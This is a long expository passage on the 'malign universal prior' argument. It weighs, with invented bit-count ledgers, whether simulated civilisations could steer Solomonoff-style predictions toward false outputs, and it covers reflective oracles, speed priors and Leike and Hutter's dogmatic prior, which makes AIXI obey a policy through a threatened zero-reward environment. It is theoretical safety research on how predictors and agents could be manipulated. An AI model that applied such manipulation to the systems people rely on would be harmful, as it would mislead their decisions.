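His estimate for Adversaria is just as uncertain. Eight bytes is enough to write down any pattern in a square of 8 by 8 cells. Xu supports the choice with a ten-cell pattern that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a related game called HighLife. He says he isn't an expert, and nobody has shown that any of the 2^64 possible patterns leads to intelligent life. Six bytes for the rules is the smallest of four figures he lists for different machines. The others are 32, 39 and 96 bytes, so the largest exceeds the smallest by 720 bits.

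### An invented ledger

The next table shows how sensitive the comparison is. All its numbers are invented. They produce the totals of 1,000 and 980 bits in the earlier example, where the adversarial hypothesis was 20 bits shorter.

| Entry | Honest hypothesis | Adversarial hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 300 | 60 |
| Starting conditions | 50 | 64 |
| Pointer to the sensor | 650 | none |
| Output rule for the message | none | 36 |
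| Willingness to try | none | 10 |
| Choice of these data | none | 810 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 |

Here A is 60 + 64 + 36 + 10 = 170 bits, and the choice of data takes 810 bits because s is 190. As in that example, M assigns the false bit a probability close to 1.

Now suppose that s is 30 bits larger, at 160, which means that important uses of M have a billion times more weight among the honest programs than we first assumed. The choice of data then takes 840 bits, and the adversarial total rises to 1,010. This reverses the result, because the honest hypothesis now has about 1,000 times the weight of the adversaries, and the false bit gets a probability of about 0.1 per cent.

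Nobody knows any of the important entries to within 30 bits. Xu's range for a universe with agents is nearly 8,000 bits wide. Even his guess about versions of the prior has a range of ten bits, which is enough to change the odds from 30 to 1 in favour of the honest hypothesis to 30 to 1 against it.

A better estimate of A would require a simple set of laws and a starting state from which intelligent life is known to evolve. A better estimate of H would require a complete physical theory and a short way of pointing to a camera within it. A better estimate of s would require knowing how common important uses of M are across all computable universes. Writing down explicit programs would establish only upper limits on these lengths. Proving that the honest program needs 1,000 bits would require ruling out some 2^1000 shorter programs, and the halting problem means that no general method can do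 this.

### Simple laws, evolved life and late times

Three of the obstacles that Wyeth lists concern the entries in A. The first is that Adversaria's laws must be simple, though they can be longer if that shortens another entry by as much.

Intelligent life must also evolve in Adversaria without the program describing it. Suppose an adversarial program includes a 500-bit description of intelligence to populate its universe. An honest program can use the same 500 bits to search Predictoria for intelligent beings and then point to one of their sensors. It doesn't need Adversaria's laws, so the adversarial program has no advantage. Evolution helps the adversaries because their intelligence then requires no bits beyond those for the laws and starting conditions.

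But evolution takes time, which leads to the problem Abram Demski noticed. The output rule has to start reading after the inhabitants have taken control of the place it reads, and the number of such a late step may take many bits to write down. If Adversaria were as old as our universe and had one step per Planck time (about 5 × 10^(−44) seconds), it would now be at about step 8 × 10^60. Writing down an arbitrary number of that size takes about 200 bits, more than all of A in the invented ledger.

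The inhabitants can avoid most of this by waiting for a step with a short description. In this example, step 2^203 arrives when the universe is about 22 billion years old, and "2 to the power 203" might take only about 15 bits. If they don't want to wait eight billion years, they can choose a step with a longer description. With ten extra bits, there is a suitable step about every 11 million years, and with 30 extra bits, about every ten years. The inhabitants also need to know which of these steps the output rule will use, or be ready at several of them.

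Some simple rules would require the inhabitants to keep control for much longer. A rule with one number, N, might read a bit at steps N, 2N, 3N and so on. To reproduce a record of a billion bits, the inhabitants would have to keep control until their universe was a billion times as old as when they started. Adding a second short number for the interval between readings would solve this and make the rule only a few bits longer. One participant in the online debate proposed a rule that begins reading only after a particular signal appears at a fixed place. If the signal is simple but would never arise naturally, the inhabitants can take as long as they like before they produce it.

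The honest hypothesis has a similar problem with time. Xu reports Christiano's reply that a program that predicts what someone will type next also has to start reading at a particular moment, which is complicated to specify. The person typing didn't choose that moment for its short description. Late times therefore add some bits to A, but not necessarily more than the honest hypothesis needs to specify its own starting time.

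### A program that makes the update without agents

Cohen objected that the adversaries must compete not only with the ordinary honest hypothesis but also with a program in M that makes the anthropic update directly. This program searches computable universes for data on which someone bases an important decision using M, and outputs those data in proportion to their weights. It involves no agents who want to manipulate its output, so it still predicts correctly when the decision comes.

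Let D be the length of this program without the choice of data. The choice takes H − s bits, as it does for the adversaries. When we compare the weights of the three hypotheses, this common amount cancels, and the probability that M gives the false bit is

2^(−A) / (2^(−A) + 2^(−s) + 2^(−D)).

In the invented example, A was 170 and s was 190. If D is 150, the direct program has a million times the weight of the adversaries, and M predicts correctly even though the adversaries outweigh the ordinary honest hypothesis. If D is 200, the direct program makes almost no difference. To change M's predictions, the adversaries therefore need both a saving larger than A and a program that isn't much longer than the direct one.

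Cohen volunteered rough numerical ranges for this comparison. He gave each range a 50 per cent chance of containing the estimate he would reach after an hour's thought.

| Step | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10 to 50 |
| The program outputs nothing before they can act | 18 | 10 to 30 |
| They guess correctly which output they control | 40 | 18 to 150 |
| They decide to imitate data behind important decisions | 15 | 8 to 35 |
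| They decide to alter the data later | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| Direct program | 30 | 18 to 100 |

The five steps for the agents add up to 96 bits, 66 more than the direct program. Cohen later lowered the third entry to 25 bits, which reduced the difference to 51 bits. The agents would then have less than a quadrillionth of the direct program's weight. But the low ends of the agents' original ranges add up to 47 bits, while the direct program's range goes up to 100, so Cohen's ranges also allow the agents' hypothesis to be the shorter one. Whether the agents can work out which output they control is a separate dispute.

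Christiano thought Cohen had made the agents' part too long. Fifteen bits for imitating the data and five for altering them imply that only about one civilisation in a million makes the attempt. He found that fraction surprisingly low, though not indefensible.

The direct program has to recognise an important decision inside a computed universe. Another program could search for something simpler, such as the most frequent sequence or the highest-energy events, and a civilisation that wanted to be found could produce these and put its message in them. Christiano considered it extremely likely that some such search is shorter than a search for important decisions. Cohen tentatively guessed that the two searches differ by only 8 to 15 bits. Neither of them wrote down a program that could settle the question.

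Christiano's other reply concerns the words "using M". Each reference machine gives a different version of the prior. The direct program has to look for people who use this particular version, so it must contain a description of the reference machine. Adversaria's program doesn't need one, because its inhabitants can guess which machine matters to them. They can work out which machines give their universe a short program, and they concentrate on people who use those machines because they have little influence over people who use other machines.

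interstice called this part of the anthropic update the "lexical update", as distinct from the "importance update", which restricts attention to important decisions. Xu's guess of one in a million to one in a billion is an estimate of the lexical part. At first interstice doubted that the adversaries gain anything from it. They want to influence universes that are simple on their own machine, and Predictoria might be simple only on another machine, which would weaken their interest in it and cancel the saving. After a reply from Christiano, interstice accepted that the saving is real. Even if a short program could find all the important uses of any given prior, someone would still have to tell it which prior to look for, and the adversaries can leave this out.

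How much they save depends on how many bits it takes to describe a machine in its own programming language. Christiano expected this to take far more bits than describing a universe with agents, because even a simple interpreter for a language tends to be much longer than the simplest universes one can write in it. Cohen replied that advanced agents can only live in a universe that supports general computation, so their program has a similar overhead. He thought that simple computations like the direct program should arise in simple universes at least as readily as simple life does.

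Wyeth gives a different reason to doubt that the adversaries could have a large lead. If intelligent life fills Adversaria, a program that computes Adversaria needs few extra bits to specify what intelligence is. An honest program could therefore compute Adversaria first, use its inhabitants as examples of intelligence, and look for something similar in Predictoria. This program would be only slightly longer than the adversarial one. Wyeth concludes that the honest pointer can't take many more bits than Adversaria's physics.

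If Wyeth's argument is right, the adversarial hypothesis's lead is at most the number of bits needed to turn examples of intelligence into a pointer to the camera. That could still be enough for a false prediction, since a lead of five bits makes M fairly confident of the false bit.

A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggested deliberately shortening the pointer. Whoever builds the predictor could let hypotheses refer to its source code, and perhaps to a supplied model of physics, while adding little to their length. An honest program could then look for the place in the universe where this code is running. That would give the honest hypothesis much of the saving that the adversaries get from the anthropic update, though the commenter aimed only to bring its weight into the same range as theirs. The proposal changes the prior, since in M itself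 a hypothesis that refers to the predictor's code has to include the code or a description of it.

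## What the adversaries would have to know

The invented ledger included 36 bits for the adversaries' output rule, on the assumption that Adversaria's inhabitants would control the place the rule reads and could work out which false prediction would benefit them. Critics have challenged both parts of this assumption, and nobody has settled either dispute with a proof.

### An output tape that nobody can see

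Cohen's objection starts from how a Turing machine works. At each step, the machine's internal state and the symbols it is reading determine what it does. Some of its instructions govern the work tapes and others the output tape.

Adversaria and everyone in it exist on the work tapes. The machine never reads its output tape, so what it writes there doesn't affect Adversaria, and no experiment in Adversaria can reveal it. Knowing all of Adversaria's physics wouldn't help, because the physics comes from the instructions for the work tapes. In Cohen's version of the prior, every set of output instructions is equally likely, whatever the other instructions are. So for any machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an otherwise identical machine that writes a 0 there is equally likely.

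Cohen gives the example of a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes, one input tape and a binary alphabet. It reads three symbols at a time, so it can be in 10 × 2³ = 80 situations. In each one it can write a 0, a 1 or nothing, so there are 3^80 possible sets of output instructions, or about 1.5 × 10^38. Guessing the right set is about as unlikely as correctly guessing 127 coin flips in a row.

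Counting 127 bits for the adversaries' output rule instead of 36 would raise their total from 980 bits to 1,071. The honest hypothesis, at 1,000 bits, would then outweigh them by a factor of 2^71.

Cohen also denies that rational agents would gamble on such a guess. Suppose someone can choose between a guaranteed reward of 0.9 and a 50 per cent chance of a reward of 1. A rational person takes the guaranteed reward rather than flipping a coin to decide which outcome to believe in and then acting as if they knew it. If every action has the same negligible chance of producing the desired output, Adversaria's inhabitants should spend their resources on something else. A program could give them a baseless conviction that a particular cell is being read, but describing that conviction would take extra bits.

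Cohen grants that if the inhabitants suppose someone is running their universe to predict some data, the fact that they still exist suggests that the output has matched the data so far. He thinks this would make them cautious, since a deliberate false prediction might end the simulation. This is why he assigns five bits to the decision to alter the data in the earlier comparison. Of every 32 civilisations that try to influence their output, he expects 31 to be trying to survive and one to be trying to alter the data.

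Christiano thought this fear would rest on bad metaphysics. The definition of M supports this view, because it concerns what each program would print, and a program doesn't stop running when its output doesn't match the data.

### Influencing many output rules at once

Christiano replied that none of the 3^80 sets of output instructions would record a camera either. If Adversaria's physics were the Game of Life, a camera's data might be stored on a hard drive made of an enormous, moving pattern of cells. Finding and decoding it would take a machine with many more states. The honest hypothesis therefore needs a complicated output rule too, and the comparison should be between rules that record this camera and rules that read something the inhabitants can control.

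He illustrated this with arbitrary numbers. Suppose a fraction 2^(−1000) of all output rules record one particular camera, while a fraction 2^(−600) read the highest-energy events in the universe. An advanced civilisation could stage the highest-energy collisions in the universe and encode a message in them. This strategy would fail under nearly every rule, but the rules under which it succeeded would together have 2^400 times the weight of those that record the camera.

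The inhabitants could also target several rules at once by writing the same message in star-sized clumps of matter, in a vast number of cameras, and in the region that held the universe's starting pattern. They can ignore the rules they can't influence.

The adversaries also don't need to know which signal the machine will turn into a 1. Suppose the camera has recorded a string x, and they want M to predict that a 1 comes next. They send x followed by a 1, using photons of one frequency for 0 and another for 1. A program whose rule reads the two frequencies the other way round prints x with every bit reversed, so the camera's data rule it out. This kind of mistake can't produce x followed by a 0.

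Christiano argued that the inhabitants' influence isn't proportional to their weight. If they outweigh the honest hypothesis by 1,000 to 1, they control 99.9 per cent of the prediction. If they gamble by making the attempt in only half of the runs of their universe, the odds fall to 500 to 1, and they still control 99.8 per cent. Cohen compared this to buying a $100 pair of shoes with a probability of 1 per cent, which lowers the expected cost to $1 but also makes it unlikely that you get the shoes. Christiano is right when the inhabitants are far ahead, because making the attempt half as often then barely reduces their influence, but Cohen is right when they are far behind, because it then halves their influence.

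Cohen later accepted that the inhabitants would know something about the output. Simple output rules are more likely than complicated ones, so writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in Adversaria makes that string more likely to appear in the output. He still expected their control to be weak and imprecise.

He also objected to Christiano's comparison because the inhabitants have to divide their efforts among all the data they might imitate. It therefore isn't enough for them to control rules with more weight than the rules that record one camera. If the two universes have equally long descriptions, a 400-bit advantage is enough only when choosing this camera's data takes fewer than 400 bits.

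Timing further limits the adversaries' control. Cohen expects most simple machines that produce life to start writing output long before life appears, so by the time it does, the output has probably already failed to match the camera's data. Christiano agreed that the inhabitants therefore can't control most output rules, which leaves them the rules that start late or wait for a signal.

A lemma about the combined weight of these rules would settle the dispute. For a fixed reference machine and a fixed program w that computes Adversaria, each output rule has weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the number of bits it adds to w. The lemma would state that the inhabitants can use their knowledge of w to devise a plan under which, whichever data they choose to send, the output rules that print those data have a combined weight of at least 2^(−a).

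In the invented ledger, the adversaries lead by 20 bits with 36 bits counted for their output rule, so they stay ahead if a is below 56. A proof that a exceeds 56 for every possible plan would defend the honest hypothesis in that example. In Cohen's example, a is 127 if the plan works for only one set of instructions, and it falls by one each time the number of sets doubles. To bring a down to 56, the plan would have to work for about 2^71 of the 3^80 sets. Nobody has proved a bound of either kind for any universe that contains life.

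### Who could be using M?

Even if the inhabitants controlled the output completely, they would need to know which false prediction would help them. M's predictions are only limit-computable, so nobody in a computable universe can use M itself. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist argues that this creates a dilemma. If Predictoria has a device that gives exact values of M, no program can simulate Predictoria. If Predictoria is computable, people there must use some approximation to M, and proponents of the malign-prior argument have to show that agents who influence M also influence the approximation.

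If Predictoria has such a device, Adversaria's inhabitants could replace it in their simulation with an estimate of M that improves as they run more programs. By the time of the decision, the device has answered only finitely many questions, each to finite precision, so a long enough calculation would get all the answers right. But no computable rule can determine how long is enough, because such a rule would make M's predictions computable. The inhabitants would have to stop at some point and hope that their estimates had settled. This difficulty doesn't refute the argument, which requires only a reasonable chance of success, but nobody has estimated that chance.

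If Predictoria is computable, Adversaria's inhabitants would have to simulate themselves. Their universe can influence the approximation directly only if the approximation runs a program for Adversaria. A full simulation of Predictoria would then contain a computer that simulates Adversaria, whose inhabitants simulate Predictoria, and so on. Each simulated universe contains stars and planets irrelevant to the prediction, so every level runs more slowly than the one above it.

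Suppose the inner copy of Adversaria advances one year for every 1,000 years that pass in the outer one. After a billion years of simulation, the copy has advanced only a million years. If the outer inhabitants see the predictor read something from this copy, the event corresponds to a time in their own distant past, and they can no longer change what they did then.

They might get around this by reasoning about Predictoria's future without simulating it. nostalgebraist thinks this could work for finding the place the predictor reads, since a place used once will probably be used again. Deciding what to put there would be harder, because the inhabitants would have to forecast very far ahead in another universe.

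A commenter answered that people often influence a process they can't reproduce. If ten experts advise a government, one can guess which signs of competence the officials look for and exploit those signs, without building a copy of the government. Someone objected that the other nine experts can do the same, so predicting the outcome means reasoning about all of them.

Another commenter thought that this needn't require modelling anyone's mind. Suppose each member of a group receives different facts about a pyramid and has to find its volume. Anyone good at geometry who knows which facts each member received can tell who can find the exact volume and who can only find bounds on it. The commenter admitted that applying the example to M was speculative.

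Adversaria's inhabitants have one advantage in estimating M. Their estimate leaves out whatever their own universe has not yet printed, but they know what they intend to print and can add that contribution. They can't do this for other civilisations making the same calculation, and if each civilisation waits to see what the others will do, none of them finishes.

Christiano described how a civilisation without exact knowledge might simulate many others to learn which versions of the prior they tend to invent and which decisions they use them for. If this took too much computing power, the work would become a scientific project lasting billions of years.

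### Approximations inside approximations

One could avoid these complications by pretending that Adversaria's inhabitants know M exactly. Theorists often simplify in this way, and a commenter defended the simplification, arguing that competent agents would come close enough. nostalgebraist replied that ignoring a small error is safe in some problems but not in others.

Treating a small quantity as zero isn't safe in the equation εx² + x = 1. If ε is zero, the only solution is x = 1. If ε is 0.001, there is one solution near 1 and another near −1,001. Making ε smaller moves the second solution further away, and it disappears only when ε is exactly zero. Mathematicians call this a singular perturbation problem. nostalgebraist's example is the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing, which takes up very little space but is essential for predicting how the wing behaves.

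He suspected that the argument about M has the same character because it involves self-reference. If the inhabitants had the exact values of M, the prior they studied would be the same one that contains their universe. If they had only approximations, the programs in M would contain agents who study an approximation to M, the programs in that approximation might contain agents who study a coarser one, and so on without end. The outcome at each level depends on the level below it. nostalgebraist did not know whether the series converges, or whether the errors stay small.

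A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose each level introduces an error of 0.01 and also passes on a fraction c of the error from the level below. The total error at the top is then

0.01 × (1 + c + c² + …) = 0.01 / (1 − c).

If c is one half, the total is only 0.02. If c is 0.99, the total is 1, the largest possible error in a probability. If c is 1 or more, the sum grows without bound. Treating the inhabitants' knowledge as exact is therefore safe only if each level depends weakly on the one below.

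The commenter gave chess as an example of weak dependence. A chess program has to consider what its opponent expects it to do, what the opponent thinks it expects, and so on. Some programs handle this by assuming that both sides play at random beyond a certain depth, and they still play well. But the dependence can also be strong, as when the inhabitants print a 1 if their estimate of some probability is above 50 per cent and a 0 otherwise. A tiny error near 50 per cent can then reverse what they print.

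### Reflective oracles

In *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) propose a way to avoid the series of approximations. They observe that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable and so can't represent a world that contains another reasoner as powerful as itself. To solve this, they enlarge the hypothesis class by letting the machines consult a reflective oracle.

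A machine can query this oracle on whether the probability that a machine T outputs 1 is greater than p. T may itself query the oracle. If T always produces an output, the oracle must return yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer at random. If T sometimes runs forever, the oracle divides the probability of that happening between the possible outputs.

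*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains how this handles a machine T built to contradict the oracle. T queries the oracle on whether T's probability of outputting a 1 is above one half, then outputs a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, T outputs a 1 with probability 1 − r.

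If r is above one half, T outputs a 1 with probability below one half, so the oracle should always answer no, which would make r zero. If r is below one half, the oracle should always answer yes, which would make r one. Both cases are contradictory, so r must be one half. The oracle then answers at random and T's output is a fair coin flip, so T can't prove the oracle wrong by asking about itself.

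With such an oracle, one of the machines can compute the Bayesian mixture over all the machines. The class of hypotheses then contains its own predictor, unlike the class of ordinary programs in M. Several reasoners can therefore include one another among their hypotheses. Game theorists call the difficulty of arranging this the grain of truth problem, because each player must give some probability to what the others actually do.

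The first existence proof didn't show how to find such an oracle. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that one such oracle is limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter consider the resulting version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach, because a randomised procedure can approximate it more closely the longer it runs. But they consider it seriously limited because it still describes a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

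The ordinary version of AIXI is harder to approximate. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that it is not even limit-computable, though they construct a nearly optimal version that is. If AIXI replaced the person making the decision in Predictoria, Adversaria's inhabitants would have no general procedure for guessing its choice that was sure to settle eventually on the right answer.

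Reflective oracles remove nostalgebraist's dilemma by changing the prior. Predictoria can contain someone who really uses the new prior, and Adversaria's inhabitants can ask the same oracle what that person will predict. But M gives no weight to machines that consult an oracle, so a proof that the new prior is malign would be informative but wouldn't show that M is malign.

The definition also leaves some answers open. Consider a machine that makes the same query as T but outputs the bit that matches the oracle's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The oracle can always answer yes, always answer no, or answer yes or no with equal probability without contradiction, so different reflective oracles can answer this query differently.

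Two commenters on nostalgebraist's essay disagreed about what this means for the adversaries. One expected that they could send only random noise. If they look at a prediction of their own behaviour and do the opposite, the only consistent prediction is a coin flip. If they cooperate with the prediction, several predictions are consistent and nothing determines which one the oracle gives.

The other commenter replied that the oracle could still convey a lot of information. If only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent, the oracle provides 99 bits. The critic then suggested that the oracle could predict only behaviour that doesn't depend on its answers, but withdrew this when reminded that equilibria in ordinary games often narrow down what the players will do. Both wanted a formal model, though the critic expected it to need very strong assumptions.

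Adversaria's inhabitants are more like the cooperative machine than like T, because they want the prediction to match what they print. Noise is more likely if someone benefits from a mismatch. For example, people in Predictoria might try to act in ways that Adversaria's inhabitants have not anticipated.

### A simple pattern that M can fail to learn

M's error bound may not apply when an agent uses M itself, even if nobody wants to manipulate M's predictions. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent called joint AIXI, which uses M to predict a record that includes the agent's own actions. Those actions depend on M's uncomputable predictions, so the agent can't be among M's hypotheses, and the error bound doesn't apply to the whole record.

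They adapt a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which every second bit copies the bit before it. In one such sequence, M's probability for the copied bit doesn't converge to 1, although a person would notice the pattern almost at once. For the agent, the equivalent is an environment that repeats each action back, which M can fail to learn if someone chooses the actions to mislead it.

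Rescaling M's probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes the problem for every computable deterministic environment. Whether it also works for random environments is an open question. Wyeth and Hutter also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the misleading actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that they introduced joint AIXI to illustrate such failures, not as a good solution.

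This matters for Predictoria because a camera there might record the actions of someone who uses M. If those actions depended on M's exact values, the camera's data might not come from any computable source. M could then lose its usual guarantees even if Adversaria did nothing.

### Limits on length and time

A prior can also have a true user if people can compute it. One example is the simplified Solomonoff induction from the dispute over error bounds, with programs of length N and a limit of T steps. Someone in a computable universe can use exactly this procedure, given a large enough computer.

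Adversaria's inhabitants still couldn't reproduce it exactly by running all its programs. That takes up to 2^N × T steps, and the program that computes Adversaria can take only T. If N is 1,000, they could need about 10^301 times as many steps as Adversaria has. As with M, the inhabitants would need some shortcut.

The speed prior has no such limit. One version gives a program of length ℓ that prints the data after t steps the weight 2^(−ℓ)/t, which makes the prior computable to any accuracy we choose. If we run all programs for T steps, those that have not yet printed the data can add at most 1/T to the total, because their 2^(−ℓ) factors sum to at most 1. Running each program for a million steps gives the probability to within one millionth. However, if the data have a probability of around 2^(−1000), we would need more than 2^1000 steps to get a useful estimate.

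All the numbers in the next example are invented. The last column is the program's length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. The shortcut predicts the camera's output without computing a universe.

| Program | Length in bits | Running time in steps | Total under the speed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest hypothesis | 1,000 | 2^400 | 1,400 |
| Adversarial hypothesis | 980 | 2^300 | 1,280 |
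| Shortcut | 1,100 | 2^60 | 1,160 |

Under M, the adversarial hypothesis leads the honest one by 20 bits, and the shortcut is too long to matter. Under the speed prior, that lead grows to 120 bits, which could happen if Adversaria is a smaller universe than Predictoria and its inhabitants predict the camera by efficient methods. But the adversarial hypothesis trails the shortcut there by 120 bits, because the shortcut doesn't require simulating the evolution of life. A strict limit of 2^200 steps excludes both universes and leaves only the shortcut.

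Adversaries who have to evolve in a large universe therefore lose most of their weight under these priors, even though they could more easily find a true user to influence. nostalgebraist sees a second dilemma here for Adversaria's inhabitants. He thinks people will use methods that give quick answers, which the inhabitants could understand but not influence. They could influence M, but they can't understand it well enough.

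A commenter denied that practical reasoners must prefer fast programs. Physicists accept simple theories whose exact consequences would take far too long to compute, and they make predictions using approximations. Another commenter thought that someone might estimate the weight of a simple universe by abstract reasoning, without running it. A predictor that worked this way could take Adversaria seriously despite its long running time. The dilemma therefore applies to methods that penalise running time, not to every method that people could use.

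Limits on time also leave room for adversaries that don't need a universe. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a critic suggested that the simplified induction would find a program that is itself an efficient learner and might have goals. The defender replied that the shortest way to run a program would almost never be a general learner that ends up running it. The critic answered that a description of a fairly complex world can easily be longer than a description of a learner.

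A learner can compete without being the shortest program for the data, because it can discover the pattern from the data. If it is 300 bits long and has a log loss of 750 bits while it learns, it does as well as a program of 1,050 bits that makes no mistakes. That would beat the 1,100-bit shortcut if both were fast enough. But this doesn't explain why the learner would have goals. With no time for evolution, the program would have to describe an agent with goals directly, and those extra bits would count against it.

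### Cancellation and bargaining

Christiano's argument needs the adversaries to favour the same false prediction, and one might hope that rival efforts would cancel out.

The adversaries would still distort M's prediction if their own predictions cancelled out. Suppose they together have 1,000 times the weight of the honest hypothesis, which correctly predicts a 1. Half of their weight is on programs that print a 1 and half on programs that print a 0. M then gives the 1 a probability of 501/1,001, or about 50.05 per cent, whereas without the adversaries the probability would have been close to 100 per cent.

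Threats and promises can cancel more completely. Suppose one group of civilisations threatens to reduce someone's utility by a million if they take a certain action, and another promises to increase it by a million. If the two groups have equal weight and nothing else matters, the expected effect is zero and the person can ignore both. But if the first group has 50.05 per cent of the weight and the second has 49.95 per cent, the expected effect is a loss of 1,000, which could still decide the matter when the ordinary reasons for and against the action are weak.

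A commenter on Wyeth's essay argued that we could learn nothing about what the simulators want from knowing that we are in a simulation. Wyeth replied that the simulating civilisations might share some values even if they can't coordinate, so their influence could still have a common direction. If only one suitable civilisation existed, M would already contain its values, though people might struggle to work them out.

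Christiano expects rival civilisations to bargain, because one that thinks it is mainly competing with others like itself would prefer an agreement to a contest that uses many resources. But the rivals live in different universes and can't send each other messages, so each has to work out what the others would accept. Wyeth lists this among the obstacles to the argument because computable universes don't contain an oracle for M, so their inhabitants may be unable to reason about one another.

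Reflective oracles would help with the reasoning. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2015 announcement *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, agents that model one another through such an oracle play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Wyeth and colleagues construct limit-computable strategies that come arbitrarily close to best responses in any computable game, with probability approaching 1 as the game continues.

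These results don't show that the adversaries would reach a bargain. A Nash equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as when the players betray each other in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Wyeth and colleagues' strategies also depend on learning from what happens during the game, whereas Christiano's adversaries never find out whether any of their attempts succeeded.

The civilisations might even prefer that nobody manipulated M. nostalgebraist points out that if manipulators also use something like M to work out where they are, they are making the world more confusing for reasoners like themselves. He thinks they would need some reason to expect that only others would suffer. But an agreement not to manipulate M would be hard to maintain because, as one participant in the online debate observed, the less manipulation there is, the more influence a single civilisation could gain by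 starting.

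## Counterexamples that depend on the reference machine, and whether any choice is natural

The comparison of program lengths assumed a given reference machine. A critic who can also choose the machine has a much easier task, because for some machines the prior provably leads to disaster, and the proof doesn't assume any civilisation that reasons about M.

### A prior that makes an agent obey

AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, takes one action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments, which are programs that compute the next observation and reward (or their probabilities) from everything that has happened so far. AIXI weights environments much as M weights ways of generating data, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less. The value of a course of action is a weighted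 average of rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1.

A policy is a rule that selects an action after every possible history. In their paper on bad universal priors, Leike and Hutter show how to make AIXI follow any computable policy π, even "do nothing". They begin with an ordinary mixture of environments, ξ, and define one further environment, which we can call Hell. As long as the agent follows π, Hell produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. After the first action that departs from π, it gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior is

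ξ′ = ½ Hell + (ε/2) ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Every environment in ξ keeps a fraction ε/2 of its old weight, so ξ′ still dominates all of them and counts as a universal mixture. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior.

Take ε = 0.01, so that Hell starts with 100 times the weight of ξ. While the agent obeys π, Hell and ξ make the same predictions, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. The agent assigns a probability of about 99 per cent to getting no reward if it disobeys, and otherwise it can get at most the maximum reward. Disobedience therefore has an expected value of at most 1/101, just below 0.01. Obedience is worth at least the value of π under ξ. If that value is 0.02, AIXI obeys, even if another action would in fact earn the maximum reward at every later step.

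By the theorem, if the agent has followed π so far and the value of continuing with π under ξ is above ε, then π's next action is the only optimal one under ξ′. The theorem applies when π is computable, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the sets of possible actions, observations and rewards are finite, and the weights on future rewards have a finite sum. AIXI deviates from π only when it expects almost no reward from continuing to follow it, because it then has little to lose.

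Hell has to imitate the mixture ξ, which is possible because ξ belongs to its own hypothesis class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* removes this requirement. It pairs every environment with a copy that behaves identically as long as the agent follows π but punishes any departure from π. It then shifts most of the weight to the copies. The result therefore also holds for classes that do not contain their own mixture.

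A dogmatic prior can do severe damage even in a simple task. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets one bit in three right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random. The threat has no effect on an agent that maximizes only its next reward, and such an agent learns to predict well.

Leike and Hutter also construct a machine for an agent that lives for exactly m steps and has two possible actions at each. The machine first reads m random bits, one for each step, and swaps the two actions wherever the bit is 1. Whatever the agent chooses, every resulting sequence of actions is equally likely, so every course of action has the same expected reward and AIXI has no reason to prefer one to another.

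### Why the agent never finds out

A passive predictor recovers from a comparable defect. Suppose we put half of the weight on a false hypothesis F and only 0.005 on the original prior M. The new prior gives every string at least 0.005 times the probability M gives it, so its total log loss exceeds M's by at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. If F predicts a disaster at the next step, the predictor sees the next bit whether or not it believed F, and a wrong prediction rules F out.

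AIXI never gets this correction because it never disobeys. Hell's predictions about disobedience are wrong, but its predictions about obedience are as good as those of ξ, so its weight never falls. This is compatible with a theorem Leike and Hutter cite, which shows that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. The theorem does not cover policies that AIXI never tries.

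The standard remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent samples an environment from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. In the example, about one draw in 100 would produce an environment other than Hell. If the best policy for that environment departs from π, the agent disobeys and discovers that it is not punished.

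Exploration is risky because a threat may be real. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp, an exploring agent, must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. BayesExp is guaranteed to eventually behave near-optimally, but it can meet this guarantee by entering a trap, where every action is about equally bad. Bayesian agents don't need added exploration in a restricted class of environments where they can always get back to any situation, provided they look further and further ahead.

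In Wyeth's version of the Adversaria argument, simulators threaten to punish people in Predictoria for certain choices. Hell has the same structure, but its weight comes from the designer's choice of reference machine. The theorem therefore proves that a universal prior can contain a threat that controls an agent forever, but not that simple universes on an ordinary machine contain threats of comparable weight.

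### Random sequences on which a prior does not settle

Even for passive prediction, some universal priors lack convergence properties one might expect. If a fair coin produces the data, M's probability for the next bit tends to one half with probability 1. This allows exceptions, such as an endless run of heads, as long as their total probability is zero. A natural conjecture was that every exception fails some computable test of randomness.

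Such sequences are called Martin-Löf random. Levin gave an equivalent condition in terms of M. For a fair coin, the condition is that M never assigns the first n bits a probability above c × 2^(−n), for some constant c that does not depend on n. If c is 1,000, M's total log loss is never more than about ten bits lower than that of a predictor that gives every bit a probability of one half.

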